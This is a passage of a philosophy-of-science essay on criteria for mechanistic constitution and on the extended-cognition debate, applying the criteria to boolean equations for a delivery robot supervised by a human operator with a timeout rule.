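The four conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so NDC, unlike MIE, implies that anything that belongs to no set that meets them is not a component. This is hard to show, however, because the fourth condition covers every cause of the phenomenon, including those nobody has found yet, and each newly found cause may break the coupling. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that no single experiment could settle a question of constitution, even in an ideal laboratory. A single experiment can establish causation, though, if a researcher changes one thing while holding everything else fixed and sees another change.

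If a cause changes the phenomenon without changing any member of a proposed set of constituents, that set is wrong. This doesn't prove that any particular member is irrelevant, because that member might belong to a different set. To exclude the air conditioning, a researcher has to look for a set that needs it and repeatedly fail to find one. Baumgartner and Casini give no rule for when to stop looking. They say it depends on how many variables the researcher started with, the kind of mechanism and how much is already known about it.

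The final step is an inference to the best explanation, or abduction. The rival model, on which a touch has two separate effects, fits the same correlations but does not explain why every attempt to change the folding without changing its supposed components fails. If the potassium and the other components make up the folding, every such attempt must fail. Baumgartner and Casini mention a similar idea from the philosopher Robert Causey, who held that when all attempts to explain a lawlike link causally have failed, identity is the only explanation left.

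This inference depends on the quality of the search behind it. If two effects have separate causes that no available instrument can reach, researchers will also fail to separate them. In *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel later proposed a further constraint on interventions, meant to allow unambiguous inferences.

The reliance on failed attempts is also why Baumgartner and Casini think that constitution is not a kind of causation. Someone who claims that X causes Y claims that a suitable intervention exists, whereas someone who claims constitution, or denies causation, claims that no such intervention exists.

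### Laboratory practice

Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, tested NDC on the research Craver used as his model, which asks whether long-term potentiation (LTP), the strengthening of connections between nerve cells, is part of how animals learn. Neuroscientists kept trying to change LTP or learning without changing the other, although they could have closed the question early if one experiment in each direction were enough.

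In 1986 Morris and colleagues reported that AP5, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, impaired rats' learning in the water maze at doses that also blocked LTP. In 1995 Bannerman found that rats with earlier training in a maze in another room learned normally under the drug, although it still blocked LTP. The drug may simply have disturbed the rats' movements, a problem the trained rats had already learned to cope with. In 1989 Castro and colleagues found that rats learned poorly after their hippocampus had been stimulated until its connections could strengthen no further, but in a 1993 follow-up by Jeffery and Morris, the animals with more LTP learned better. Some mice bred without a gene needed for LTP also learned the maze.

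Şerban and Holm read such results as attempts to break a coupling, some of them successful. In the AP5 case, the drug changed LTP without affecting learning, which NDC allows a component to do. The training broke the coupling, because it changed what the drugged rats knew without changing their LTP. This shows only that LTP is not a complete set by itself. A larger set might still need it, as with the kidneys, and Şerban and Holm also decline to infer from one such result that LTP is irrelevant.

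They make a good case that scientists don't treat a pair of experiments as decisive. The evidence for NDC in particular is weaker, because researchers who study ordinary causes are just as cautious. Alcohol impairs memory and inhibits LTP, but it also disturbs cell membranes, so any careful researcher would want to rule out other ways it could impair memory before blaming the loss of LTP. Şerban's own later paper finds only causal relations in such experiments, which also weakens the evidence for NDC.

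### Needed members of sufficient sets

Mark Couch and Jens Harbecke define constitution without interventions, by adapting J. L. Mackie's theory of causes. In Mackie's example, a short circuit causes a house fire. The short circuit could not have started the fire alone, but it was enough together with oxygen and combustible material, which would not have been enough without it. The fire could also have started another way, such as by a lantern tipping over. The short circuit was therefore an *insufficient* but *non-redundant* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition, or an INUS condition.

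Couch's *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* (2011) defines a component as an INUS part of the mechanism that realises a capacity. Suppose a structure has parts A, B, C and D. If A, B and C are together enough for the capacity and each of them is needed, they are components and D is not. In the eye, the light-sensitive cells of the retina are components of colour discrimination, while waste products floating in the fluid are not. Couch objects that Craver's 2007 test describes evidence for relevance without explaining what relevance is.

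Harbecke (2018), in *Two challenges for a boolean approach to constitutive inference*, gives an exact version of a theory he first published in *Mechanistic Constitution in Neurobiological Explanations* (2010). An activity φ partly constitutes a phenomenon ψ if and only if:

1. φ belongs to a combination φX₁ that is sufficient for ψ and has no surplus members;
2. φX₁ is one entry in a list, φX₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ … ∨ Xₙ, where each entry is sufficient for ψ in this way, ψ never occurs without at least one of them, and the list has no surplus entries; and
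3. when φ and X₁ occur together, they lie within the region that ψ occupies, and ψ lies within the region that they jointly occupy.

The list handles redundancy by giving each kidney its own entry. The left kidney, with the rest of the system, is enough to regulate the blood, and so is the right kidney. Each is needed in its own entry, though the body can do without either one. Couch instead asks what was necessary on a given occasion. He says the lights might have come on without anyone touching the switch, but the switch was needed in the sequence that actually occurred. His approach works less well, because he describes the phenomenon as the amount of filtering done by a particular kidney, which guarantees that the kidney is needed.

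Harbecke's theory also applies to causal chains. Comparing cases with and without each factor is difficult when one factor causes another, as when an engine running in gear turns the wheels. Harbecke therefore tests together only factors that do not cause one another, one "slice" of the mechanism at a time. The engine and the wheels belong to different sufficient sets, and both count as constituents.

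These comparisons require the cases to be alike in every other relevant respect. Baumgartner and Casini object that changing a part may also change the phenomenon by a separate route. Harbecke replies that the phenomenon cannot change unless some component does, so if it changed by a separate route, another component also changed and the cases were not alike. The reply preserves the method's logic, but researchers can never check every other component, and Harbecke accepts that their knowledge on this point is only inductive.

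Harbecke's main example also shows how far practice is from the strict rules. Domes and colleagues gave people the hormone oxytocin or a placebo 45 minutes before scanning their brains as they looked at emotional faces. Harbecke takes the results to show that oxytocin is a component of the activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, that underlies empathy and trust. He admits that he turned statistical results into a plain yes or no. The study's title also states that oxytocin *attenuates* the amygdala's responses, so it is odd to include it in a set sufficient for activity there.

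### What each criterion takes for granted

On the regularity approach, the bottom bracket seems to be a component after all. Pedalling moves the bike only if the bracket is in place, so the bracket is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are sufficient to move the bike, much as oxygen is in Mackie's example of a fire. The table compares this with the other criteria.

| Criterion | Both kidneys | Bottom bracket | Can it exclude? | What someone must settle first |
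|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM, stronger reading | Only if nothing compensates | Out | Yes, but its experiments are impossible | What the system S is |
| Krickel's phases | In | Out | Yes | What the system S is |
| MIE | Test gives no verdict | Test gives no verdict | No | Where the process starts and ends |
| NDC | In | Out | Yes, inductively | Which region the phenomenon occupies |
| Regularity | In | Apparently in | Yes, inductively | Which region the phenomenon occupies |

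The last column matters most for drawing boundaries. NDC uses a thin notion of parthood, on which one thing is part of another if its region of space and time lies inside the other's. Baumgartner and Casini note that mechanists take clarity about such relations for granted. That is reasonable for a mouse and its hippocampus, but for the delivery robot the region itself is in dispute. If the crossing occupies a strip of road for twenty seconds, the operator in another building fails the parthood condition, and no experiment on him could change that. If the crossing occupies every place the process runs through, he meets the condition, and whether he is included depends on the coupling. Excluding him in the first case follows from how the region was chosen, while excluding him in the second requires a finding about what changes what.

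Craver and colleagues gave up the region and ended up with a test that can't exclude anything. They could have given up the region without this result, since the older test for an active causal route uses no region either and correctly excluded the robot's lamp. But anyone who relies on the older test accepts that components are intermediate causes, a commitment NDC was meant to avoid.

The regularity approach also faces this problem, even though being a needed member of a sufficient set does not depend on location. Mackie devised the INUS condition for causes, and the manager's choice of threshold was a needed member of a set sufficient for the robot to cross, just as the short circuit was for the fire. Only Harbecke's third clause excludes her decision from the mechanism. Couch needs a similar restriction, and gets it by starting from a structure that someone has already picked out and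 by requiring the mechanism and the capacity to be present at the same time.

Harbecke's third clause also requires the phenomenon and its complete mechanism to fill the same region. An investigator might therefore try to discover the region instead of assuming it, by finding out what was sufficient for the crossing. But without a region to limit the search, the sufficient sets would include the manager, the engineers who built the lidar and the people who laid the road, so the investigator would still have to decide where the crossing began.

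## The earlier attempt to settle the boundaries of cognition this way

Philosophers of mind ran into the same difficulty when they used mutual manipulability to decide where thinking takes place. Someone who multiplies two large numbers with pencil and paper relies on the paper to hold the intermediate results, and nobody disputes that the paper helps cause the answer. Defenders of *extended cognition*, such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers, hold that the paper can also be part of the thinking. Critics such as Fred Adams, Ken Aizawa and Robert Rupert reply that the thinking takes place in the brain, which only uses the paper.

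The two sides disagree about what makes a process cognitive, and neither accepts the other's definition. Under Clark and Chalmers's parity principle, we should call a process outside the head cognitive if we would call it cognitive inside the head. In their best-known example, Otto has a memory disorder and keeps addresses in a notebook, which they think does for him what memory does for other people. Adams and Aizawa require a cognitive process to involve *non-derived content*, which is content whose meaning nobody has assigned. The notebook doesn't meet this requirement, because an address in it means something only because people use ink marks that way.

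Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, tried to avoid this disagreement by asking how to find the boundaries of mechanisms in general. Biologists have to do this for mechanisms of every kind, so a test that works for those mechanisms should work for thinking too, without any definition of thinking. He chose MM, which both sides could accept as neutral because Craver had not devised it with this dispute in mind.

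Kaplan also applied the test to animals. A gecko holds on to a wall through weak forces between the wall and the millions of tiny hairs on its feet. A surface that attracts the hairs more strongly makes the gecko stick harder, but according to Kaplan, gripping does nothing to the wall, so he counts the wall as a background condition. Bluefin tuna swim about seven times faster than their muscles alone should allow, partly by using swirls of water that they make with their tails. Swimming produces the swirls, and the swirls probably affect the swimming, so Kaplan counts them as components. He leaves out a current driven by the weather because it can affect the fish but the fish can't affect it. Otto's notebook passes the test provisionally, because changing an entry from 53rd Street to 56th Street would send Otto to the wrong place, and giving him things to remember would make him write in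 it.

Kaplan's exclusions are less secure than his inclusions. He adopts the weaker reading of MM, on which failing the test is not grounds for exclusion, yet he excludes the wall and the current because they fail it. Whether the wall fails also depends on what one measures. Gripping doesn't change how attractive the surface is, but it does change the load on the wall, because the force between foot and wall pulls on both. Pedalling loads a bicycle's bottom bracket in the same way.

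### Copying coloured blocks

Kaplan's main evidence about people came from an experiment that Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz published in 1995. Subjects sat at a screen with three areas: a pattern of coloured blocks called the model, a supply of blocks, and an empty workspace. They had to copy the model as quickly and accurately as possible by dragging blocks with a mouse, while a device tracked their eyes.

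If people solve the task mainly in their heads, someone copying a block should memorise its colour and position, fetch a matching block and put it down. That takes two eye movements, from the model to the supply and from the supply to the workspace. For most blocks, however, subjects made at least two movements between the model and the supply alone. They looked at the model, picked up a block, looked at the model again and then put the block down, presumably using the first look to get the colour and the second to get the position.

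Pelz reports in the thesis *Visual Representations* that the model had eight blocks, and that the most common of the subjects' five strategies was to look at the model twice for every block, or sixteen times in all. Someone who used working memory (the short-term store for information in use) to its full capacity would need only four looks for the whole pattern.

In another version of the experiment, subjects had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. They could see the model from there and still do the task, but it took them about three times as long. Further control experiments addressed the possibility that blurred peripheral vision had slowed them down.

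Kaplan takes the two results to satisfy the two halves of MM. Giving people the task produces the characteristic eye movements, and preventing the eye movements changes how people perform the task. He therefore counts the eye movements as components of a cognitive process, although they take place outside the brain. Ballard and colleagues called them "an integral part of the economical execution of the task", which is a weaker claim, since people might still be able to do the task without them, but less economically.

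In another chapter of the thesis, *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, Pelz supports the weaker reading. People are well able to memorise several blocks at once, but they look again because a glance takes less effort than remembering. Later researchers have studied how the balance between the two shifts. Luo and Franchak (2022), for example, asked how physical effort and the difficulty of memorising affect it. Looking and remembering can therefore partly replace each other. A defender of extended cognition can conclude that looking does some of the work of memory, while a critic can conclude that people rely less on memory when the information is in front of them.

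### Whether the boundary has to come first

Baumgartner and Wilutzky's *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?* (2017) is the most thorough reply to Kaplan. It begins with the proof that MM's top-down interventions are impossible. If MM requires them, neither the eye movements nor brain activity passes the test, and cognition has no components. Only dualists, who hold that mind and body are separate realms, and eliminativists, who hold that only one of the two is real, could welcome that result.

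Baumgartner and Wilutzky therefore repair MM with Woodward's relaxed interventions, which may change a whole and its components at the same time. The repaired test is usable, but they argue that it presupposes the answer, as it did for blood flow. If the eye movements are part of matching the blocks, fixing the gaze changes both at once, and the relaxed rule permits this. If the matching happens entirely in the brain, fixing the gaze is an ordinary intervention on an outside cause of the matching. Researchers can't tell which kind of intervention they have made until they know whether the eye movements are part of the matching.

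Even if the two sides agreed to ignore this circularity, the data would equally fit a model in which the experimenter's instructions separately affect the matching and the eye movements. The same alternative model exists for brain activity, so critics of extended cognition face the same problem as its defenders.

Baumgartner and Wilutzky conclude that drawing the boundary is a pragmatic matter of weighing the virtues of competing models. As in the argument for NDC, the model with constitution explains why nobody manages to separate the matching from its supposed parts, and it predicts that nobody will. The model without constitution is simpler, since it has fewer kinds of dependence, and it probably fits better with what most cognitive scientists already believe. Baumgartner and Wilutzky expect each side to prefer the virtues that favour its own model, which would replace one stalemate with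 another.

At least one of these virtues may be more than pragmatic. If a model predicts that no future experiment will separate two things, a single experiment that separates them is ordinary evidence against the model. Baumgartner and Wilutzky accept that experiments can refute a claim that a particular process is a constituent, but they point out that this does little to settle the general dispute, because defenders of extended cognition need only one cognitive process with a part outside the brain.

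In a footnote they add that Kaplan misunderstood what MM is for. On their view, the definition of the phenomenon sets the boundary, everything that happens inside it is a part, and MM then picks out the relevant parts. This is true of the 2007 formula, whose first condition is parthood. But Craver also wanted to use MM to demarcate mechanisms, as Baumgartner and Casini later emphasised. The two positions are compatible if the boundary of a mechanism is just a line around its relevant parts. MM can then draw that line only within a region that somebody has already chosen.

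### The coupling-constitution fallacy and trivial extendedness

Kaplan left out the parthood condition, which exposed him to an objection that Adams and Aizawa had long pressed against Clark and Chalmers. The objection is that they commit the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is to infer that something is part of a process because it interacts causally with that process. The metal strip in a thermostat expands when the air warms up, but this doesn't make the air part of the strip's expansion.

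Krickel argues in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* (2020) that requiring the influence to run in both directions does not avoid the fallacy. Being tired makes people sleep, and sleeping makes them less tired, so changing either one changes the other, but neither is a part of the other. Kirchhoff, however, denies in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* (2017) that causes and constituents exclude each other, arguing that a causal factor can also be a constituent in systems whose parts continuously influence one another.

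Krickel restores the parthood condition and denies that this begs the question. Parthood is necessary for being a component but not sufficient, since a person's digestion may also go on during the copying without being a component. She takes the phenomenon to be the subject's whole behaviour, from the start of the task until the last block is in place. To deny that the eye movements are parts of that behaviour, someone would have to say that the copying stops whenever the eyes move, or that it happens in a different place.

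By this argument, the subject's arms are also part of the cognitive mechanism. A different pattern of blocks makes the arms move differently, and holding the arms still prevents the copying, so arm movements pass the test as well as eye movements do. In the same way, the lips are components of speaking and the legs are components of finding one's way to a museum. Nobody would regard these as discoveries about where thinking takes place. Krickel calls this problem the *challenge of trivial extendedness*. Kaplan had remarked that limb movements "naturally seem like background conditions", but his own test classifies them as components.

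Hewitson, Kaplan and Sutton (2018) suggested examining how specific an intervention's effects are. Stopping someone's heart ends every mental performance, but no interference with the heart would change a performance in fine detail. This test excludes the heartbeat but not the arms, because nudging a subject's arm just before she places a block changes the copy slightly.

Krickel's own solution starts from the fact that psychologists use tasks such as block-copying to learn about a general capacity, such as working memory, that people also show in other behaviour. She describes a capacity by its input and output, which for working memory are receiving some information and recalling it a short time later. Researchers can turn these into an actual task in many ways. A component is *behaviour unspecific* if it is a component in all of these versions, and *behaviour specific* if it is one in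 only some of them. Krickel defines a cognitive component as a part that passes MM and is behaviour unspecific.

Arm movements fail this condition, because subjects could tell a computer where to put each block. Krickel leaves eye movements undecided, since she knows of no study of whether blindfolded people can copy a pattern by touch. But her definition already seems to exclude them, because repeating a telephone number that somebody has just read aloud is also recalling information shortly after receiving it, and does not require looking at anything. Eye movements would have a better chance of counting as cognitive if the capacity were memory for visible patterns. So whether they count depends on how broadly someone describes the capacity, much as the list of candidate parts depends on how someone describes the phenomenon.

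Krickel's most promising case is gesture. People gesture on the telephone and in the dark, they gesture more when a task gets harder, and they solve fewer problems when they aren't allowed to gesture. She thinks gestures may be cognitive components of solving spatial problems, though perhaps not of social communication. To confirm this, researchers would have to find gestures in every version of a spatial task, and a single version without them would refute it.

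### The newer test and the charge of bias

Kaplan returned to the subject with three co-authors in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* (Gillett, Whyte and colleagues, 2022). They concede that he should not have omitted parthood, and they adopt the 2021 account, in which components lie between an input and an output. In the block-copying experiment, the input consists of the instructions, the starting arrangement and the signal to begin, and the output is the subject's performance. Neither giving people the task nor fixing their gaze acts on the copying as a whole, so the impossibility proof does not apply. Gillett and colleagues also reject the charge of circularity, arguing that inquiry sets the boundaries and nobody has to define them beforehand.

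This answers the impossibility proof well, but it is less effective against the critics of extended cognition, who have always accepted that things outside the brain can cause what people do. If a component is simply an intermediate cause, Rupert can agree that the eye movements are components of the copying and still deny that moving one's eyes is thinking. Gillett and colleagues partly recognise this gap, since they recommend adding Krickel's condition. They think eye movements plausibly meet it, but the telephone number case makes that doubtful.

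Gillett and colleagues also apply the test to fish, using experiments that Kaplan had not described. For the top-down half, researchers filmed swimming fish with high-speed cameras and found that black surfperch shed swirls that push them forward, while bluegill sunfish shed swirls that mostly point sideways and give little thrust. For the bottom-up half, Gillett and colleagues cite an experiment in which Liao and others put fish into water with artificial swirls, and the fish used their muscles less. But the 2021 test requires researchers to manipulate the same kind of activity as they record, and artificial swirls may not be the same kind of thing as the swirls a fish sheds. Together, the experiments show that fish make swirls and can exploit swirls, but not quite that they exploit the ones they make.

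Other authors have taken up the tests. The biologists Japyassú and Laland adopted MM in a 2017 paper on spider cognition. Based on the 2021 test, Smart counted Microsoft's HoloLens headset as a component of its wearer's thinking. Smart is more cautious in *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition* (2022), which describes five problems that philosophers must solve before they can explain extended cognition by extended mechanisms.

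Baumgartner and Casini find it mysterious that anyone regards the 2021 test as neutral. They call it "unequivocally biased" towards extended cognition because it can include things but never exclude them. Baumgartner and Wilutzky had made the same point earlier about reading MM as only a sufficient condition.

They are right about the logic. A particular positive result may still be correct, because a test can be reliable whenever it gives an answer. The bias appears when someone applies the test to many cases. It can show that a process is extended but never that one is confined to the brain, and defenders of extended cognition need only one success. Combining it with a test that can exclude things, such as the older test for an active causal route, would remove this imbalance. The combined test would probably still include the eye movements.

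### What carries over to people and machines

Some of these difficulties depend on the notion of cognition. When the question is who or what took part in a robot's crossing, it doesn't matter whether the notebook or the planner has non-derived content. There is also no established theory that crossings take place inside one skull, so appeals to what most scientists already believe are weak here.

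The rival model, which leaves out constitution, also loses much of its appeal. It treats a phenomenon and its supposed parts as separate things that always change together. Baumgartner and Wilutzky can take that possibility seriously because they assume that mental processes are not reducible to physical ones. Few people would say that a robot's crossing is not reducible to the messages, calculations and wheel movements that make it up.

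The need to choose a region first does not depend on cognition. If engineers block the remote operator's console, the robot will stop or not stop regardless of whether they count the control room as part of the crossing, so they can't use the result to choose a description. If they describe the crossing broadly enough to include the operator, many other things become candidates for inclusion too.

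Trivial components are also a problem for human-machine systems. The robot's wheels pass any reasonable test for being part of the crossing, and so does the thumb of an operator who presses "go" without reading the message. To find out what took part in the *decision* to cross, an investigator could borrow Krickel's idea and vary how the robot and the operator carry it out. If the robot announced its choice instead of driving, it would still need its planner but not its wheels. If the operator could approve by speaking, he would not need his thumb, but his assessment of the traffic, if he had made one, would still play a part. This version of the condition doesn't require a theory of thinking, but it does require a description of the decision that doesn't depend on how anyone reports or executes it.

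The bias of a merely sufficient test also carries over, and here it could benefit a firm that wanted to report that people take part in its robots' decisions. The firm could use the 2021 test on its operators without risking an unwelcome answer, because some operators would pass and the test would leave the question open for the rest.

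## The criteria applied to a supervised delivery robot

A few yes/no equations can describe the robot's crossing, so readers can apply the criteria by hand. Craver and colleagues interpret their experiments using on/off variables and refer to Judea Pearl's work for variables with more than two values. The robot case, including its equations and calculations, is original to this discussion.

Each letter stands for something that happens (1) or doesn't (0):

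- T: the robot reaches a kerb and the road looks clear.
- K and L: the camera and the lidar report a gap.
- P: the planner proposes to cross, which sends the operator a message.
- M: the logger makes an entry.
- G: the operator presses "go".
- N: the operator refuses.
- R: the timeout rule is in force.
- C: the robot crosses.

The equations are:

- K = T
- L = T
- P = K or L
- M = P
- G = P
- C = G or (P and R and not N)

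By the last equation, the robot crosses if the operator pressed, or if the planner proposed crossing, the rule was in force and nobody refused. Nothing in the model determines T, R or N. N is 0 below unless stated otherwise. Setting N to 1 also sets G to 0, because one operator can't both press and refuse. The manager's threshold is included in P. If it had its own variable, that variable would behave much like R, because the robot's arrival at a kerb doesn't change the threshold.

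The operator in these equations is attentive only in the sense that he presses whenever a message arrives, and G = P does not represent whether he looks at the road first.

### One set of calculations for both tests

MIE requires three experiments. In the inhibition experiment, we set T to 1, force the part to 0 and compute C. In the stimulation experiment, we set T to 0, so that the robot stands at a kerb with traffic in view, then force the part to 1 and compute C. In the activation experiment, we switch T from 0 to 1 and check whether the part changes.

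The same results can be used to apply MM. Its bottom-up half requires only that one intervention on the part changes the crossing, and Craver allowed the intervention to either stimulate or inhibit the part. If we run the top-down half by supplying the input, it is the same as the activation experiment.

| Part | Inhibited, no timeout rule | Inhibited, timeout rule in force | Stimulated | Changed by arrival? |
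|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or lidar (one of them) | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses | Yes |
| Planner's proposal | Waits | Waits | Crosses | Yes |
| Operator's press | Waits | Crosses | Crosses | Yes |
| Log | Crosses | Crosses | Waits | Yes |
| Timeout rule | – | Crosses | Waits | No |

An inhibited part passes if the robot waits, and a stimulated part passes if it crosses.

The planner meets every criterion, so it is a component under both MM and MIE, with or without the timeout rule. When T = 1 and P is forced to 0, nobody gets a message, so G = 0 and C = 0 or (0 and R and 1) = 0. When T = 0 and P is forced to 1, the operator gets a message and presses, so C = 1. Arrival changes P from 0 to 1. The values also match, because a proposal is the same signal whether the planner or an engineer produces it.

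If an engineer covers the camera, P = 0 OR 1 = 1, and the robot still crosses on the lidar's report. Either sensor therefore fails the inhibition test, and MIE does not settle whether it is constitutively relevant. MM does, because a false report from the camera alone sends the robot into the road, and the bottom-up half of MM requires only one successful change.

The sensors resemble the two kidneys, but each kidney does a share of the work, whereas a second report of a gap adds nothing to the first. If we hold the lidar at its actual value of 1, changing the camera's value makes no difference, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Krickel's account in its simplest form would therefore count both kidneys as relevant but neither sensor. Woodward's full account of actual causes avoids this by also letting us hold other variables at non-actual values, provided that doing so doesn't disturb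 the causal path being tested.

The older test for an active causal route also gives the correct result for the sensors. Baumgartner and Casini block the other route by fixing it at the value it would have had if the input had not changed, which is 0 for the lidar. The robot then crosses if T = 1 and waits if T = 0, so the arrival influences the crossing through the camera.

The log passes only the activation experiment. Deleting the entry doesn't stop the robot, and writing a false one doesn't move it. The stronger reading of MM therefore excludes the log, while the weaker reading leaves the matter undecided. MIE yields no result. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* describes a similar case, in which a heat sink attached to a transistor in an amplifier warms up whenever the transistor amplifies a signal but contributes nothing to the amplification. The equations also exclude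 the log directly, since C does not depend on M.

### The operator with and without the timeout

Without the timeout rule, C = G, and the operator passes all the tests. Blocking his button keeps the robot at the kerb, sending a "go" on his behalf moves it, and the robot's arrival there leads him to press the button.

Blocking his button again with the rule in force gives C = 0 or (1 and 1 and 1) = 1. The robot crosses anyway, so MIE is now inconclusive. The operator may have read the same message and pressed the same button at the same moment as before, and the only change was a setting he may not know about.

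MM still counts the operator as a component, because pressing "go" at a busy kerb would send the robot across. One could object that pressing "go" in front of visible traffic is not among the conditions relevant to explaining a normal crossing. If we accept this objection, only the top-down result remains, and the operator has the same pattern as the log.

The equation for C hides part of what happens, however. The clock releases the robot only if the operator hasn't already done so. Let Z stand for the clock running out:

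- Z = P and R and not N and not G
- C = G or Z

These give the same crossings as before, but they separate the operator's press from the clock that backs it up. If we block the clock by fixing Z at 0 and let the robot arrive, the operator presses and the robot crosses. There is therefore an active route through him, even though the clock would have triggered the crossing if he had not pressed. By the same test, there is no active route through an operator who ignores the message.

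Specifying the output more precisely has a similar effect on MIE. Suppose the operator presses after six seconds and the clock runs out after ten. Blocking his button makes the robot leave four seconds later. Craver and colleagues count "alterations to or prevention of" the output as passing the inhibition experiment. If the output is when the robot sets off, not just whether it does, the operator passes all three experiments with the rule in force.

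The design of the button matters too. A sensible engineer would make the robot ignore a "go" that doesn't answer a request:

- C = P and (G or (R and not N))

Without the timeout rule, this robot never crosses unless someone presses. But a press at a busy kerb now has no effect, because P = 0. The operator therefore fails the stimulation experiment, and MIE doesn't settle whether the operator is constitutively relevant, even though every crossing requires their approval. An engineer could get a positive result by waiting until a request goes unanswered and then sending the "go" herself, since the condition doesn't strictly require the input to be absent. But if that counts as stimulation, so does fitting a missing bottom bracket while someone pedals, and the bracket was supposed to be a part that the stimulation experiment can't detect.

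When the robot has both the safeguard and the timeout rule, neither blocking nor forcing a press changes whether it crosses. The operator then fits exactly the same pattern as the log, so the stronger reading of MM excludes him. The active-route test still includes him if he presses before the timeout.

### The timeout rule

If the operator presses, switching the rule R from 1 to 0 leaves C at 1, and arriving at a kerb doesn't change R. In that case the rule fails both halves of MM, so even the weaker reading excludes it.

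If the operator is silent, G = 0 and C = P and R. The robot crosses with the rule and waits without it, so the rule satisfies the bottom-up half. Arrival still doesn't change the rule, so, like the heartbeat in the word task, the rule is excluded on the stronger reading and undecided on the weaker one.

MIE does not settle either case, because the rule fails the activation condition. That condition says that the part's activity must be "detected" when the input leads to the output, and anyone who looked would find the rule in force. But the experiment is meant to show whether the input changes the part, and the rule was in force all day.

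Kistler holds that the same sort of experiments can show that both standing conditions and activities are constituents, and that standing conditions have been excluded only because of an unjustified prejudice in favour of changes. But his own criterion requires a constituent to be an effect of the input, so it doesn't support counting the timeout rule as one.

The regularity approach is the most favourable to the rule, because the original equation for C already lists sufficient conditions in the form the approach uses. One condition is the press, and the other combines the proposal, the rule and the absence of a refusal. Each of these elements is needed, provided that they all meet the location requirement and that the cases we compare include some in which the operator is silent. If he always pressed when asked, the second condition would be redundant, because the robot would never cross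 by that route alone. It is a separate question whether a rule, or the absence of a refusal, should count as a part of anything.

### Whether a press in a drill is the same activity

MIE's matching condition is easy to check for signals between modules but harder to check for people.

Suppose the firm tests its operator in a drill where a supervisor tells him to press "go". He presses it within a second, and a robot crosses an empty yard. On a normal shift, he watches the video for six seconds before pressing. Whether the drill matches the normal shift depends on which activity we mean. If the activity is sending a "go" signal, they match, and the drill is good evidence that the signal is a component. If it is checking the road and approving, the drill didn't include that activity. The word "approval" is ambiguous here in the same way that "activated" was for the worm's neuron.

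To stimulate the check itself, an experimenter has to give the operator something to check. She could show him a recording of an empty road while the robot faces one busy with dummy traffic. If he looks, judges the road clear and presses, and the robot drives off, she has produced the right activity artificially. She could also freeze his picture at a clear kerb. His looking makes a difference if he then holds back, at least when no timeout replaces his press, but not if he presses as usual.

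The original equations can't represent this difference, because G = P holds of someone who watches the road and agrees with the planner every time, and also of someone who never looks. We need another variable, V, which is 1 if the operator, having looked, judges the road clear. For an operator who checks:

- G = P and V
- N = P and not V

On the day of the accident, T = 1 because neither sensor detected the cyclist at dusk. If she was visible on the video, then V = 0, so the operator refuses and the robot waits, whether or not the timeout rule is in force.

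Replacing the first operator with this one also changes the results for the machine. If the planner is forced to propose crossing at a busy kerb, the operator sees the traffic and refuses, so C = 0 and the planner fails the stimulation experiment. The software has not changed, but MIE can no longer be used to establish whether it is constitutively relevant. The planner passed every test before only because the first operator added nothing to its decision.

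Changing only one sensor doesn't change the crossing. Covering the camera at a clear kerb doesn't stop the robot, because the lidar still works, and a false camera report at a busy kerb doesn't make it cross, because the operator refuses. Each sensor therefore has the same pattern as the log, and the stronger reading of MM excludes both sensors, although a robot without sensors would never move. To avoid this result, we have to disconnect the lidar before testing the camera, in line with the assumption that further interventions cancel out compensation.

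### No De-Coupling and the last step

NDC picks out a minimal set of parts such that every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one part in the set. So that the operator can be a candidate, the crossing is assumed to occupy every place the process runs through, including the control room.

Take the bare phenomenon, crossing or not crossing, and add the final command to the motors, D, to the model:

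- D = G or (P and R and not N)
- C = D

In these equations, D alone is enough, because a clear road, a false sensor report, a refusal or a change of rule can alter the crossing only by altering the command. If we added the press to the set, it would be redundant.

D is no longer enough when we add further causes. If a stone jams a wheel after the command has gone out, the robot stays put although D = 1. The set therefore needs a variable that registers the jam, and the obvious candidate is the turning of the wheels. This variable also registers every change that D registers, so D is redundant. Only the turning of the wheels is left in the set, and NDC excludes the operator, the planner and both sensors.

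The same problem threatened to exclude the car's engine, and here it threatens more components. Baumgartner and Casini wanted to keep the engine, so they would presumably want to keep the planner too. Their best defence is probably that a yes/no crossing is too coarse a phenomenon. How much a finer description helps depends on what it adds.

Adding the time of departure, which brought the operator back under MIE, makes no difference here. Blocking the press delays both the robot and the wheels by four seconds, so the press is still surplus.

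Adding the manner of release to the phenomenon does make the operator a component. Let the phenomenon have three values: the robot doesn't cross, it crosses on a press, or it crosses on a timeout. Suppose the operator is about to press in the tenth second when a colleague distracts him, and the clock runs out instead. The wheels turn exactly as they would have done, but the phenomenon has changed, so the wheels are no longer enough on their own. A set containing the wheels and the press covers every cause, and both are needed because the distraction changes only the press and the jammed wheel changes only the wheels. The clock's running out is also a component, since it could replace the press in the set.

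If the firm abolishes the timeout rule, a press becomes the only way to cross, the third value disappears, and the wheels again register everything. NDC then excludes the operator. NDC thus includes him exactly when the robot could have crossed without him, whereas MIE includes him only when his press is necessary.

NDC still leaves out the planner unless the description of the phenomenon distinguishes a robot waiting with a request open from one waiting without having asked. With that distinction, if the operator is away and there is no timeout rule, a cause that makes the planner send a proposal changes the phenomenon without changing the press or the wheels, so NDC includes the planner. In general, NDC includes a step in a chain when the description of the phenomenon covers a difference at that step that doesn't show up in later steps.

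These inclusions depend on how the phenomenon is described, so they shouldn't be treated as discoveries. Someone who describes it as "crossing on a press" has already mentioned the press. Describing the crossing in stages is less suspect, because an investigator can do so before knowing who or what acts at each stage. Kistler quotes Krickel's objection that theories of this family represent the phenomenon by a single variable, although mechanisms take time and change as they go. Krickel's own account avoids this difficulty because it relates a part to earlier and later phases. If S includes the control room, the robot's waiting at the kerb causes the press, and the press causes the robot to move off.

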